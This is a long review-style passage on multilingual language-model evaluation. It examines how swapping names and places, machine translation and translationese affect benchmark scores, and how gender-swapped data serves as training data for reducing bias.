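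In Arabic, models can even be more accurate on longer entities. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, built CAMeL-2, which pairs 58,086 Arab and Western entities in Arabic with their English forms. They asked models to pick out the entity in short Arabic and English texts. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B.

| Entities | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
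|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Foods | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |

The large gaps for places and women's names almost disappear in English. The places are the same in both languages, so ignorance of the Arab world can't be the main reason. Many Arab entities have names that are also ordinary Arabic words. The name of the dish *makloube* is spelled the same as the adjective "flipped", while "lasagna" in Arabic letters has only one meaning. Most of the largest models were right nearly 90% of the time on common Arab place names with no other meaning, but barely 70% of the time on those that are also ordinary words.

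Other languages that use the Arabic script add to the confusion. The name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane looks like the Persian word for "weight", and models did worse on places and foods whose names are also common strings in Persian, Urdu and similar languages.

Models did badly on entities that occur fewer than ten times in a large web corpus, but also on those that occur more than a million times, because such frequent names are so often ordinary words too. They did worst on entities that form a single token. A word that is always one token gives the model the same input whether it names a town or means "proposed", while a name split into several tokens is easier to recognize as a name.

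It is unclear how much of this applies to arithmetic. A model has to recognize *makloube* as a dish to pick it out of a sentence, but it can add up plates of *makloube* without knowing what they are. Ambiguity matters more when a substitute could be read as a verb or a number, or when the problem depends on what the thing is. For example, the model had to know which animals the Somali words named to count their legs. The difficulty there was vocabulary, and a Somali teacher writing in English would probably have used the English words.

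### What the error counts can and can't isolate

Karim and colleagues also had a language model sort 18,887 wrong answers by type. Misunderstood family relations made up 4.5% and errors with units or currency 4.0%, so only 8.5% of the errors were plainly about culture. They conclude that the swaps mostly caused errors less directly, by disrupting reasoning and calculation in general.

The percentages don't support that conclusion, because the total includes errors on the original problems and errors that a model would have made in either version. Subtracting the errors on the original from the average for the six swapped versions gives a better estimate of the errors the swaps added.

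| Type of error | Original | Average swapped version | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 1,362 | 1,495 | 133 |
| Calculation | 890 | 938 | 48 |
| Family relations | 65 | 131 | 66 |
| Units or currency | 0 | 124 | 124 |
| Misread problem | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| Other | 0 | 24 | 24 |

By this count, family relations and currency account for about 43% of the added errors. The effect of the swaps would then be much more specific, and much easier to trace to particular items, than it appears from the 8.5% figure.

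The 43% figure isn't reliable either. According to the labels, none of the more than 2,300 wrong answers involved misreading an original problem or making an error with dollars or feet, which is hard to believe. The labelling model may have been more likely to label a mistake as a currency error when the problem used gourdes. If so, some of the 124 are ordinary mistakes that it mislabelled. The researchers checked only 50 of the labels by hand.

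The totals also seem to contain a mistake. They list 3,276 errors for Llama-3.1-70B and 3,272 for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, in nearly the same proportions. Given its accuracy, the larger model should have had around 970. If the smaller model's answers were counted twice, more than 2,000 of the 18,887 errors should not be in the total.

Money and business terms appear in 35.2% of all problems but 44.8% of the failed ones, and food appears in 14.4% of all problems but 22.2% of the failed ones. People, mostly personal names, appear in 90.7% of all problems and 89.2% of the failed ones, which fits the idea that new names do little harm. Problems about money may be harder even before the swap, though, since they tend to involve percentages and several steps. Testing this would require checking whether models fail the original versions as often.

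### A design that could support a cultural explanation

A better experiment needs three scores for each model: O on the original problems, C on a same-culture control swap, and T on the version for the target culture. The total fall then splits into two parts:

O − T = (O − C) + (C − T)

The difference O − C is the drop in score that any swap would cause. It includes the loss of memorized answers and any faults that the templates and the program introduce, provided that the control goes through the same steps. For example, the control would have to replace "Lisa" with another American name through the same blank in the template, leaving the same stray spaces around the punctuation. The difference C − T is the part of the drop that could be due to culture. If O, C and T are 95.0%, 93.8% and 93.0%, the total drop is 2 points, but at most 0.8 points can be cultural.

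A difference of 0.8 points is too small to detect with one filling per problem. If 56 of 1,198 answers switch between right and wrong, the 95% margin on the net change is about 1.2 points either way. Filling each template ten times for both cultures could shrink the margin to about 0.4, if the changes are mostly independent across fillings. It would also show whether a loss comes from Pakistani entities in general or from one unlucky choice, such as replacing the chocolate bars with sai bhaji.

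The substitutes should be equally rare and have the same number of tokens. Momna is far less common in English text than Lisa, so the control needs some American names that are just as uncommon. An and Rudinger point out that "Nancy" is one token for BERT but two for GPT-2, so the names have to be matched separately for each model. For languages like Arabic, the matching should also account for the names' other meanings.

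However, matching changes the question from whether pupils in Pakistan get worse answers to why they do. Pakistani names are rare in the training data because there is less text about Pakistan, and a wrong answer affects a pupil in Karachi the same way whether rarity or something deeper caused it. An unmatched comparison is the right one for the first question, and a study could easily report both.

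None of this accounts for damage found only in the target version, T. A curry sold by the box, for example, appears only in T, so the formula counts its effect on the score as cultural. Human solvers from both cultures can reveal such damage if each person sees only one version of each problem.

| Americans on the Pakistani version | Pakistanis on the Pakistani version | Likely reason for a model's loss |
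|---|---|---|
| As good as on the control | As good as on the control | The item is sound, and the model is at fault |
| Worse | As good | The item needs local knowledge that the model lacks |
| Worse | Worse | The item is damaged |
| As good | Worse | The substitute makes sense only to outsiders |

Only the top two rows support a cultural explanation. The solvers also need to be able to flag an item as odd, since most people can divide 64 by 8 whatever is in the boxes.

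People make careless mistakes, so each item needs several solvers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had four people answer each question in a test meant to be easy. On the 136 questions for which they report final results, 9% of the human answers were wrong, and a reviewer attributed every error to the solver, not the question. At that error rate, one wrong answer is weak evidence that an item is flawed, but three wrong answers out of four would be a reason to reread it.

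### How stable current models are

The same benchmark gives some idea of how far the 2024 results still apply. Kelly and colleagues wrote three close variants of each question by renaming entities, reordering clauses or changing the layout, and tested 18 models from 2026. A model passed a group only if it answered the original question and all three variants correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total.

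On the groups about mathematics and following procedures, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 98.3%, and two Gemini 4 models passed 97.5%. Smaller models were much less dependable, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite passing 46.5% and GPT-6 Luna 30.0%. The test was harsh because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development.

For the twelve best models, the first question in a group was about as hard as its variants. The questions were new, so no model could have done better on the first one by memorizing it. This result is consistent with the idea that changing names lowers scores only slightly when models haven't memorized the questions. However, the benchmark doesn't test names or customs from different cultures, and many of its variants change something other than a name.

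Some variants were much harder than others for no obvious reason. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to it, 78 were wrong, while the other three questions together produced 11 wrong answers. Reviewers had checked the group and found nothing wrong with it. If something similar happened to a Somali version of a word problem, nearly every model would get it wrong, and this would look like a shared cultural weakness.

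A loss of 2 points on grade-school arithmetic would now be surprising for the strongest models. They make so few mistakes on these problems that a couple of dozen damaged items could easily outnumber their real errors. A team that sees such a loss should suspect its data first and read the items the model got wrong. With small models, which many people use because they are cheap or run on a phone, real sensitivity to names and wording is still plausible, so the control swap is worth running.

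## Translated wording, and comparison with natively written tests

A problem translated from English keeps some of its English phrasing as well as its English names, and entity substitution changes only the names. Azime and colleagues didn't let their language model retranslate anything, so when Camari and Julani replaced Mandy and Benedict, the rest of the translated wording stayed the same.

In English, the two of them "agreed to have monthly interest of 2%". The Swahili translation, *Wamekubali kuwa na riba ya kila mwezi ya 2%*, follows the English almost phrase by phrase: "they have agreed", "to have", "interest of every month", "of 2%". The sentence contains no name or currency, so entity substitution leaves it unchanged. Readers can understand it, but a Swahili-speaking teacher writing the problem from scratch might have worded it differently.

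The automatic similarity check also discourages better wording. If a model rewrote the whole problem in more natural Swahili, the rewrite could fail the check, and the problem would go back to using the name Mandy and dollars.

### What translation leaves behind

Traces of the source language in translated text are called translationese, a term that the linguist Gellerstam introduced in 1986, according to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026). Translated text also tends to be simpler and more conventional than native text, and to state explicitly what the original only implied. Simple programs can reliably distinguish translated from native text, and can also identify the source language.

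One sign of translation in Chinese text is a surplus of function words (small grammatical words). For *Translationese-index*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models translate the same English passages twice, once literally and once idiomatically. Function words made up 50.2% of the literal versions and 46.5% of the idiomatic ones. Pronouns, which Chinese can often omit where English can't, made up 5.9% and 5.2% respectively. Three students of English and translation rated the versions from 0 to 5, with 5 the strongest translationese, and gave the literal ones an average of 3.38 and the idiomatic ones 1.90.

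Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, one on each kind of translation. They score a translation y of a source text x by

T = log P_literal(y | x) − log P_idiomatic(y | x)

The score T is high when the translation is more probable under the model trained on literal text. It correlated moderately with expert ratings (0.42) but very little with BLEU and COMET, two standard measures of translation quality. A team that checks its translations only with those measures can therefore miss translationese.

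Native speakers can correct translationese, but the amount of work varies widely. In *PLURAMATH* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026), native speakers checked machine translations of 500 math problems into each of 18 languages. They revised fewer than 10 problems in Hindi, 305 in Slovak and all 500 in Kazakh. The faults included wrong mathematical terms and damaged formulas as well as overly literal phrasing, so these counts don't measure translationese alone. The counts also partly reflect how strict each reviewer was, because each language had only one or two reviewers.

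Having a language model rewrite the text is cheaper but may not remove the translationese. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models' own writing contains some translationese in every language tested, and more in languages other than English.

### How the wording can raise or lower a score

Translated wording can help a model that learned mostly from English text. If a Chinese question keeps the English word order and translates a technical term piece by piece, the model may connect it with English text from its training data, perhaps even with the original question. The model then answers correctly partly because the wording follows English instead of natural Chinese.

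Translation can also make a question unclear or wrong. Barth and Rehm (2025) point out in *Multilingual European Language Models* that one mistranslated option can change an entire multiple-choice problem. The two effects work in opposite directions, and there is evidence for both.

The best evidence that closeness to English helps comes from *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), which tested 25 models on the same questions in English, in an existing human translation and in a new translation by a language model. Belebele tests reading comprehension, and XNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another.

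| Test | Human translation | Language model's translation | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 94.1% | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| XNLI | 81.2% | 87.1% | 91.2% |

The models did better on the language model's translation than on the human translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, although only 12 of the differences were significant. On XNLI, the gap to English was 10 points with the human translation and 4.1 with the language model's. A team that used only the language model's translation would conclude that models handle these languages much better than a team that used only the human translation would.

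The proposed explanation, that a language model's translation stays closer to the English, is plausible. But a translation with fewer mistakes would also raise scores, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found that translation errors are associated with lower accuracy, even after controlling for faults in the English original and for whether the model could answer the question in English.

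Machine translation had a similar effect in *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages. All 11 models scored lower on average when Google Translate, rather than a person, translated the English questions. The average loss ranged from 0.4 to 5.8 points, though scores rose in a few languages, including Russian and Swedish. These questions ask for a short fact about a particular person, place or event, so one mistranslated name can make a question unanswerable. Machine translation therefore seems to make a test easier or harder depending on the translation system and the kind of question.

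### How the concern began

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, showed that translated wording can change conclusions about models. They worked mainly with XNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Professional translators had translated each item's two sentences from English separately.

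If both English sentences mention a car, the Spanish translation might use *coche* in one and *automóvil* in the other. The translated sentences then have fewer words in common, and models of the time relied heavily on shared words when judging that one sentence implied another.

Artetxe and colleagues trained models on either the original English examples or the same examples machine-translated into Spanish or Finnish and back. They tested one model, RoBERTa, on XNLI items machine-translated into English. Its average accuracy was 77.7% after training on the original examples and 82.3% after training on those translated through Finnish. Earlier researchers had attributed such gains to more varied training examples.

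To test that explanation, Artetxe and colleagues had native speakers write 2,490 new examples in Spanish. On these, the multilingual model XLM-R scored 81.0% after ordinary training and between 80.8% and 81.4% after training on translated text, which is no clear gain. But training on translated text raised scores by about one point when the test used professional English translations of the same examples.

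Further tests in English showed that training on text translated into Finnish and back made RoBERTa less dependent on shared words but worse at handling opposites, which is part of the task. Its accuracy rose from 64.9% to 80.6% on items designed so that shared words mislead, but fell from 72.9% to 56.6% on items about words with opposite meanings.

A team choosing between these training methods would have picked a different one depending on whether its test was translated. Entity substitution wouldn't have prevented this, because replacing a person's name with the same local name in both sentences leaves *coche* and *automóvil* unchanged.

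### Separating cues from errors in Chinese

Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tried to measure how much translated wording helps. They split the effect of translation into two parts:

score on the translation − score on a natural version = cues + errors

Cues from English raise the score, and errors in meaning lower it. If cues added 4 points and errors removed 3, the translated score would be only 1 point too high, and the test would look nearly accurate. Nobody can calculate this difference directly, because the natural version of the same items doesn't exist. Lin and colleagues tried several indirect measures instead.

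Three OpenAI models answered 296 questions from MMLU and Belebele, both in the original English and in English that a language model had translated back from Chinese. On average, they scored 2.2 points higher on the originals, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 4.4. The result depends on GPT-5.4 mini, which often returned no readable answer. Without that model, the difference is 1.5 points, and the interval includes zero (−0.8 to 3.9).

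Even a reliable difference of this kind would be hard to interpret. Round-trip translation can introduce mistakes, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. It is also an odd way to measure English cues in the Chinese text, because any cue lost in translation into Chinese can't help a model reading that text.

They also compared the translated MMLU questions with 545 Chinese questions from INCLUDE, a collection of local exam questions in 44 languages. The three OpenAI models scored about the same on both sets, while DeepSeek's model scored 7.8 points lower on the translated questions and Qwen-Max 12.5 points lower. If translation made questions easier for every model, these five and the sixth model tested should all have scored higher on the translated set. The Chinese models may be better at natural Chinese, or they may know more of what Chinese exams cover.

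In the most direct test of the effect of wording, a language model rewrote 119 translated questions in more natural Chinese, with instructions to preserve the meaning, options and answer. The average score rose by 10.3 points on questions with strong translation traces, of which there were only about 30, and fell by 1.5 points on those with weak traces.

If natural wording raises scores on some questions, the translated wording had been lowering them. Unclear translation could explain this, whereas helpful English cues in the translated wording would have raised scores.

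However, Lin and colleagues chose the strong-trace questions from model results, not by reading them. All three OpenAI models had answered these questions correctly in English, and at least one had missed each of them in Chinese. Scores on such questions tend to recover on a second attempt. If each of three models had a 90% chance of answering any Chinese question correctly, independently of the others, they would average 63% on the questions that at least one missed. On another attempt, their average would return to 90% without any improvement in the wording. The OpenAI models had answered the weak-trace questions correctly in both languages, so their scores on those could only stay the same or fall. The averages also include two Chinese models that weren't used in the selection, so chance may not explain the whole difference.

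Two other problems make the result fragile. In an early run, English-centred and Chinese models seemed to react differently, but the prompt had printed the letter of each rewritten option twice, and the difference disappeared after Lin and colleagues corrected it. With the corrected prompt, however, GLM-4.5 gave readable answers to only 34% of the rewritten questions, so they excluded it from the main analysis. Without GLM-4.5, the average gain across all the questions is 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. Including it raises the gain to 3.9 points, and the interval no longer includes zero.

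The rewriting also introduced faults. One rewrite dropped the list of statements that the question was about, and a stricter second reviewer passed 46 of the 50 rewrites in a sample. The average gain on those 46 was 0.9 points. These experiments do not provide a number that a team could subtract from a translated score to correct it.

The audit found that in 2 of 228 sampled questions, the Chinese version was an entirely different question from the English one with the same number. Both were in world history. Other teams can look for this fault by comparing the position of the correct answer in the two languages, which was enough to find both cases.

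### When translation changes what an item measures

A translated test can give consistent scores and still measure something different from the original. *Lost in Translation* (2026) examines this with items that measure how strongly a model prefers stereotyped sentence endings. It compares each item's score in English with the score of its translation, and then with the score of a reworded version in the same language.

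For ten models, the slope from scores on the translated items to scores on their rewordings was 0.83 in Hindi and 0.82 in Spanish. The slope from the English items to their translations was 0.16 in Hindi and 0.46 in Spanish. If scores on two English items differ by 10 points, a slope of 0.16 predicts a difference of only 1.6 points between their Hindi translations. The scores are stable within Hindi, so unreliable measurement can't explain the weak link with English.

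Two models can have the same average score in Hindi even if one repeats the stereotypes it shows in English and the other has quite different ones. This is another reason to check a bias test's stereotypes with local people before changing any names.

### Translated MMLU against seven native tests

Comparing a translated test with a native one lets researchers examine proxy validity, which is whether the translated test leads to the same conclusions about models as the native one. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues gave 29 models both MMLU translated by DeepL and native tests in the same languages. They compared seven pairs of tests across Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish.

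They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each pair of tests agreed on the ranking of the models. Tau is 1 if two tests put every pair of models in the same order, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The 29 models form 406 pairs. Ignoring ties, two tests with a tau of 0.89 disagree on about 22 pairs, and two tests with a tau of 0.51 disagree on about 99.

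| Native test | Rank agreement | Added share of variation explained | Evidence of added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 0.128 | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 0.024 | Robust |
| Lithuanian questions from INCLUDE | 0.87 | 0.076 | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 0.041 | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.009 | Marginal |
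| Estonian questions from INCLUDE | 0.72 | 0.059 | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 0.035 | None |

High agreement on rankings can be misleading because strong models do well on almost any test. The 29 models range from under 2 billion parameters to more than 70 billion, and a test on nearly any subject would put most of the large ones above most of the small ones. Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether the translated score predicts the native score better than the model's size and general skill in the language do. They compared two regressions:

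native score = a + b × log(size) + c × (Belebele score)

native score = a + b × log(size) + c × (Belebele score) + d × (translated MMLU score)

The Belebele score in the same language is used as a proxy for language skill. If the second equation predicts native scores significantly better than the first, translated MMLU adds information. The third column of the table shows how much more of the variation between models the second equation explains.

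They called the evidence robust if the improvement was significant, the 95% interval for d excluded zero, and the result remained positive and significant when they removed any one family of models. Results in the marginal group were significant with all the models but failed at least one of the other checks. For example, the Danish result lost significance without the Llama models, and the Estonian INCLUDE result lost significance without the Qwen models.

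These labels describe how dependable the improvement is, not how large it is. For the Estonian school exams, model size and Belebele already explained 95.4% of the variation, and the translated test explained about half of the remainder. For facts about Sweden, the added share was larger, but with only 29 models it could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

How well translated MMLU predicts model rankings on a native test largely follows how much the two tests overlap in content. Swedish entrance exams include subjects that MMLU also covers, but translating MMLU does not add questions about Swedish politicians. The share of culturally sensitive questions in the native test is a weaker predictor. More than 95% of the Danish citizenship questions were automatically labeled as sensitive, yet translated MMLU predicted model rankings on them fairly well.

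The test of facts about Sweden, which agrees least with MMLU, is also the only one in which models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Its poor agreement could come from the Swedish content, the answer format or both. Thellmann and colleagues note that separating the two effects would take another open-ended test with little local content, or a multiple-choice test of similar Swedish facts.

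Belebele, the control for language skill, isn't entirely independent either, because it is also translated. If some models are particularly good at reading translated text, their Belebele scores already reflect that. This could make translated MMLU appear to add less than it would if language skill were measured with a natively written test.

For someone choosing a model, agreement on the best models matters more than agreement across all 29. The five best models were the same in the pairings for the Swedish exams, the Estonian school exams and the Lithuanian questions. For the Danish citizenship tests and the facts about Sweden, only three of the five matched. A translated test might be good enough to rule out weak models but still lead a Danish public service to choose the wrong one.

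### Agreement with users' judgments

A native test isn't automatically a good measure of what users want. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the rankings of 30 models on several tests with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. The comparison used Spearman's correlation, another measure of rank agreement on which 1 is perfect.

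For Chinese, the correlation was 0.68 for CMMLU, a test made from Chinese exam questions, and 0.47 for a machine-translated MMLU. Other researchers often cite these figures as evidence for native tests in general, but they come from one native test in one language. CMMLU also differs from MMLU in both its questions and its wording, so the gap could come from either or both.

With 30 models, the estimates are rough. A standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.43 to 0.84 for CMMLU and 0.14 to 0.71 for the translated MMLU. Because the same models were tested on both, a direct comparison would be more precise than these overlapping intervals suggest, but the difference is still too uncertain to support a general rule.

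Some translated tests had higher correlations than the native one. In Chinese, the correlation was 0.86 for MGSM, a translation of GSM8K problems, and 0.82 for translated ARC science questions. MGSM also reached at least 0.71 in the other four languages. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends less on language and is less affected by translation. The subject of a test may therefore matter more for these correlations than whether it was translated.

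The votes also depend on what users ask for. Wu and colleagues examined requests from Chatbot Arena and another collection of conversations, and found that writing tasks made up 30% to 45% of them in each of six languages. A model can please these users without knowing much about Chinese law or history. A test of such knowledge may be useful even if it predicts their votes poorly.

They also attribute the difference between machine-translated MMLU (0.473) and Global MMLU (0.487) to better translation. With 30 models, a difference of 0.014 is far too small to support that explanation.

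### Local questions and translated questions

MultiLoKo allows a wider comparison, because Hupkes and Bogoychev had native speakers write questions for each language under the same rules. The writers worked from passages in the most visited Wikipedia pages in their language, after annotators had excluded topics known around the world. Each language has 500 questions, half for development and half for a hidden final test. The English questions have also been translated into the other 30 languages, so a model can answer either native or translated questions in Bengali, for example.

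Individual scores depended heavily on whether the models answered local or translated questions. GPT-4o's scores on the two sets differed by up to 22 points in one direction for one language and 14 points in the other direction for another. Gemini 2.0 Flash had nearly the same range. The paper defines the sign of this difference in two contradictory ways, so the size is more reliable than the direction.

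Chance explains only part of the differences in score. With 250 questions in each set and a score around 34%, differences of up to about 8 points for a single language are within the usual margin of error, but differences above 20 points are well outside it. Even these larger differences don't measure the effect of translationese alone, because the local questions also cover different subjects and some writers may have asked easier ones. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog questions, which had the second-highest average score, were easier.

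On average across languages, the differences mostly cancelled out, and the ranking of the 11 models didn't change. This seems to contradict the poor agreement for facts about Sweden, possibly because the MultiLoKo ranking averages over 30 languages and thousands of questions, while the Swedish result is for one language. A model's unusual weakness in Swedish would barely affect the MultiLoKo ranking but could easily change the Swedish one. Translated questions may therefore be adequate for finding the best model overall, but not for measuring how good it is in Swedish or identifying which language needs more work.

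In the same data, the three best models scored 3 to 6 points higher on local questions in the local language than on the same questions translated into English. Some knowledge is evidently easier for the models to use in one language than in another. A test originally written in English about English-speaking countries measures little of that knowledge.

### Localized versions of one translation test

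The comparisons so far used translated tests that kept their original entities. *CULTIVAR* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) changed the entities in a test of machine translation. It started with 200 sentences from FLORES, a widely used set of English sentences translated into many languages. GPT-5.5 adapted each pair of sentences to a particular place, preserving the sentence structure where possible. The resulting test covers 27 combinations of language and place, such as German for Switzerland and Chinese for Singapore.

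For each combination, one person who knew both languages and had lived in the place checked all 200 pairs. Reviewers accepted about 70% of the adaptations without changes and edited most of the rest. The reviewer of the Filipino pairs left 193 unchanged, while the reviewer of the Hindi pairs set in Germany edited 198. This difference may be due as much to the reviewers as to the adaptations.

The new entities hardly affected the ranking of 32 models that translated the sentences into English. Spearman's correlation between the original and localized rankings was at least 0.93 in every case. Most models' scores on BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, changed by less than 2 points on average. Two models lost more than 8 points, which Chen and colleagues see as a possible sign that they had adapted too closely to FLORES.

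The place mattered more within a single language. Compared with the original Chinese sentences, average scores rose by 0.9 points when the content was about the United States and fell by 1.5 for China and 4.3 for Singapore. A Chinese speaker who checked the work of ten models counted 199 errors in the American version and 277 in the Chinese one. Of the errors in the Chinese version, 54 involved writing Chinese names in Latin letters, a difficulty the American version doesn't have. But the British version had 279 errors and none of that kind, so the spelling of Chinese names can't explain the whole American advantage.

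If model rankings stay the same after a benchmark's entities are swapped, the original may already have been a good guide to how well models translate local text, or the localized version may have the same faults as the original. The adapted sentences still have the structure of sentences first written in English. Only a third test set, written from scratch by people in each place, could show which explanation is right.

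### The missing comparison with swapped tests

These studies provide fairly good evidence that substitution, like translation, can't add knowledge that the source never tested. A Swedish version of MMLU with new names and places would still cover the same subjects as the American original.

It is less clear whether swapping entities makes the rest of a translated test a better or worse proxy for a native one. Swapping might help if foreign names confuse some models more than others, but it could also make the proxy worse by damaging items. The studies of proxy validity compare translated tests with native ones, while Chen and colleagues compare localized sentences with their originals. No published study seems to give the same models a plain translation, a swapped version and a native test of the same skill.

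The closest comparisons between translated and natively written items come from two adapted bias tests, KoBBQ and PakBBQ. Their newly written items also cover different stereotypes from the transferred or translated ones, so a lower score on the new items could come from the subject, the wording or both.

A better experiment would vary the wording and the entities separately.

| | Original entities | Local entities |
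|---|---|---|
| Translated wording | Plain translation | Ordinary swapped version |
| Wording revised by native speakers | Natural text about foreign people and places | Natural text about local people and places |

All the models would take these four versions and a native test on the same subject. If agreement with the native ranking improves from left to right, the local entities help, and if it improves from top to bottom, the wording was the problem. The revisers must not change the difficulty or the answer, and a second person should check this, because even careful rewrites lost information in the Chinese study.

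The experiment would need many models and a fairly long native test. With 29 models, the 95% interval for the Danish rank agreement ran from 0.73 to 0.90, so an improvement from 0.82 to 0.85 would be hard to detect. The interval for Estonian INCLUDE was wider, from 0.58 to 0.83, perhaps partly because it had only 224 questions. Grade-school arithmetic would be a poor subject for the strongest current models, which solve nearly all of it in any version. Reading comprehension or everyday reasoning would leave more room for differences, and local writers could produce several hundred questions without specialist knowledge.

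## Training models on swapped data

Teams that swap entities in training data usually want either a model that gives the same answer whether Mandy or Camari owes the money, or a model that knows more about Camari's part of the world. Swapped data suits the first aim much better than the second.

A team can train a model to ignore names by giving it versions of a problem with different names but the same answer. If Mandy, Camari and Andrea all have to repay 106, the model can't reduce its errors by using the borrower's name. Made-up words would have the same effect as realistic names.

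Teaching a model about a culture is harder, because a swapped dataset contains little information about it. A program makes the dataset from the English problems and a list of substitutes, so everything it contains about the target culture comes from that list. A language model that picks the substitutes can add some of its own knowledge and mistakes. But the original answers must still be correct after the swap, so no answer can depend on a local fact.

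### Gender-swapped training text

The first aim has a longer history in research on gender bias, where the method is called counterfactual data augmentation. For a sentence such as "She is a nurse", researchers add "He is a nurse" to the training text. If 90 of 100 sentences about nurses use "she" and 10 use "he", adding a swapped copy of each gives 100 sentences with each pronoun, so the job no longer predicts the pronoun.

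Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, added swapped text when training a small version of GPT-2 to imitate a larger one. They made the swaps with a dictionary of word pairs such as "father" and "mother". They then had the small model continue sentences about professions. For each group of professions, they divided the number of texts about the less common gender by the number about the more common one, so 1 means equal numbers. The average ratio was 0.49 after ordinary training and 0.75 with the swapped text added. It reached 0.90 when they also evened out the larger model's predictions for male and female versions of a sentence. The small model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

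Swapping words and names associated with four American racial groups worked less well. The spread in how favourably the model wrote about the groups fell only from 0.258 to 0.231 when swapping the text was the only change. Gupta and colleagues suggest that names are a weaker signal of race than words like "mother" are of gender. Their program also replaced first names and surnames independently, which can produce mismatched pairs.

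The gender improvement didn't carry over to other tasks either. When Gupta and colleagues used the new model to classify biographies by profession, the classifier was no fairer. In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders (2024) had more success because they swapped the biographies used to train the classifier itself. They chose biographies in which gender and profession were strongly linked. Without swaps, the share of correct positive classifications differed by 13.3 percentage points between men and women, and dictionary swaps cut this to 5.5. A team that wants a model to ignore names in a particular task should therefore make the swaps in that task's training data.

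### Errors in the swapped text

Gupta and colleagues read 500 sentences produced by dictionary swaps and found 22 incorrect (4.4%), mostly because of mismatched pronouns. One says of the baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia, who has a man's name, that "she only allowed 1 hit". The same kind of error gave Aleksandr the pronoun "her" in the Moldovan chores problem.

Tokpo and Calders found that one dictionary method for swapping gendered words turned "her Bachelor and Masters" into "his Spinster and Mistresses". It also produced an Anthony who discovered programming "after teaching herself some Python", because the dictionary didn't include "herself". They then trained BART, a small text-generating model, to swap gendered words by imitating the dictionary method's output, and it made the same mistakes.

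BART was trained to reproduce those swaps, errors included, so this result doesn't show that every model trained on faulty text picks up the faults. The biography classifier got most of its benefit from uncorrected swaps, and correcting them only reduced the gap between men and women from 5.5 points to 4.4. Faulty grammar seems to matter much more for a model that writes text than for one that only has to ignore gender.

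Later methods have mostly improved the grammar. Researchers added grammatical information to the dictionaries and matched male and female first names. Tokpo and Calders used one model to find words that didn't fit their context and another to replace them. They also found that ChatGPT usually wrote good swaps without special training. For example, it changed "Miss Earth" to "Mr. Earth", while the dictionary method made the winner a man but kept the title "Miss Earth". Their main objection was the cost of using ChatGPT on a large scale.

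Swapped text can be false even when its grammar is better. In another of their examples, a man "converted from Orthodoxy to Roman Catholicism" in 1579, and ChatGPT changed the new faith to Islam, which made the sentence fluent but false. This wouldn't matter for a classifier trained to ignore religion, but a model meant to learn history would learn an error. The same problem applies to any swap in a text that states facts about real people or places.

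### The experiment with localized math problems

Azime and colleagues ran the most direct test of entity swaps as training data for other cultures. They translated GSM8K's training problems with NLLB-200, an open translation model, and discarded translations that scored poorly on an automatic quality measure. They then ran the 1,500 best translations in each language through their localization pipeline. Some had nothing to swap, including about 150 of the 1,500 in Kinyarwanda.

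They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9b on four datasets: the translated problems, English problems, the localized problems, and all three together. The preprint's text describes the English problems as the original GSM8K, but according to its table, they contain local entities. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Each trained model then took the translated and localized versions of the test in 17 languages, 16 of them African and the other French. The result for each language is a gap:

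gap = score on the localized test − score on the translated test

Azime and colleagues count a language as "native robust" if the gap is above zero, and the table shows how many of the 17 languages qualified. The preprint's figures match the runs with 1,000 training examples in the version published in 2026. In the published version's main table, the number of examples varies by language.

| Training data | Llama, 1,000 examples | Llama, size varies | Gemma, 1,000 examples | Gemma, size varies |
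|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| English | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Localized | 7 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| All three | 11 | 14 | 10 | 16 |

When trained on 1,000 localized examples alone, Llama scored higher on the localized test in 7 of 17 languages, and Gemma did in 12. If higher and lower scores were equally likely, a model would score higher in 12 or more languages about 7% of the time. The preprint reports eight such counts, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one reaching 12 would be about 45%.

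Many of the gaps are also tiny. Each language has 750 answers (250 problems with three prompts each), so one answer changes the score by 0.13 points. Llama's gap in Igbo, one of its seven robust languages, is a single answer. Three of the other six have gaps of two or three answers.

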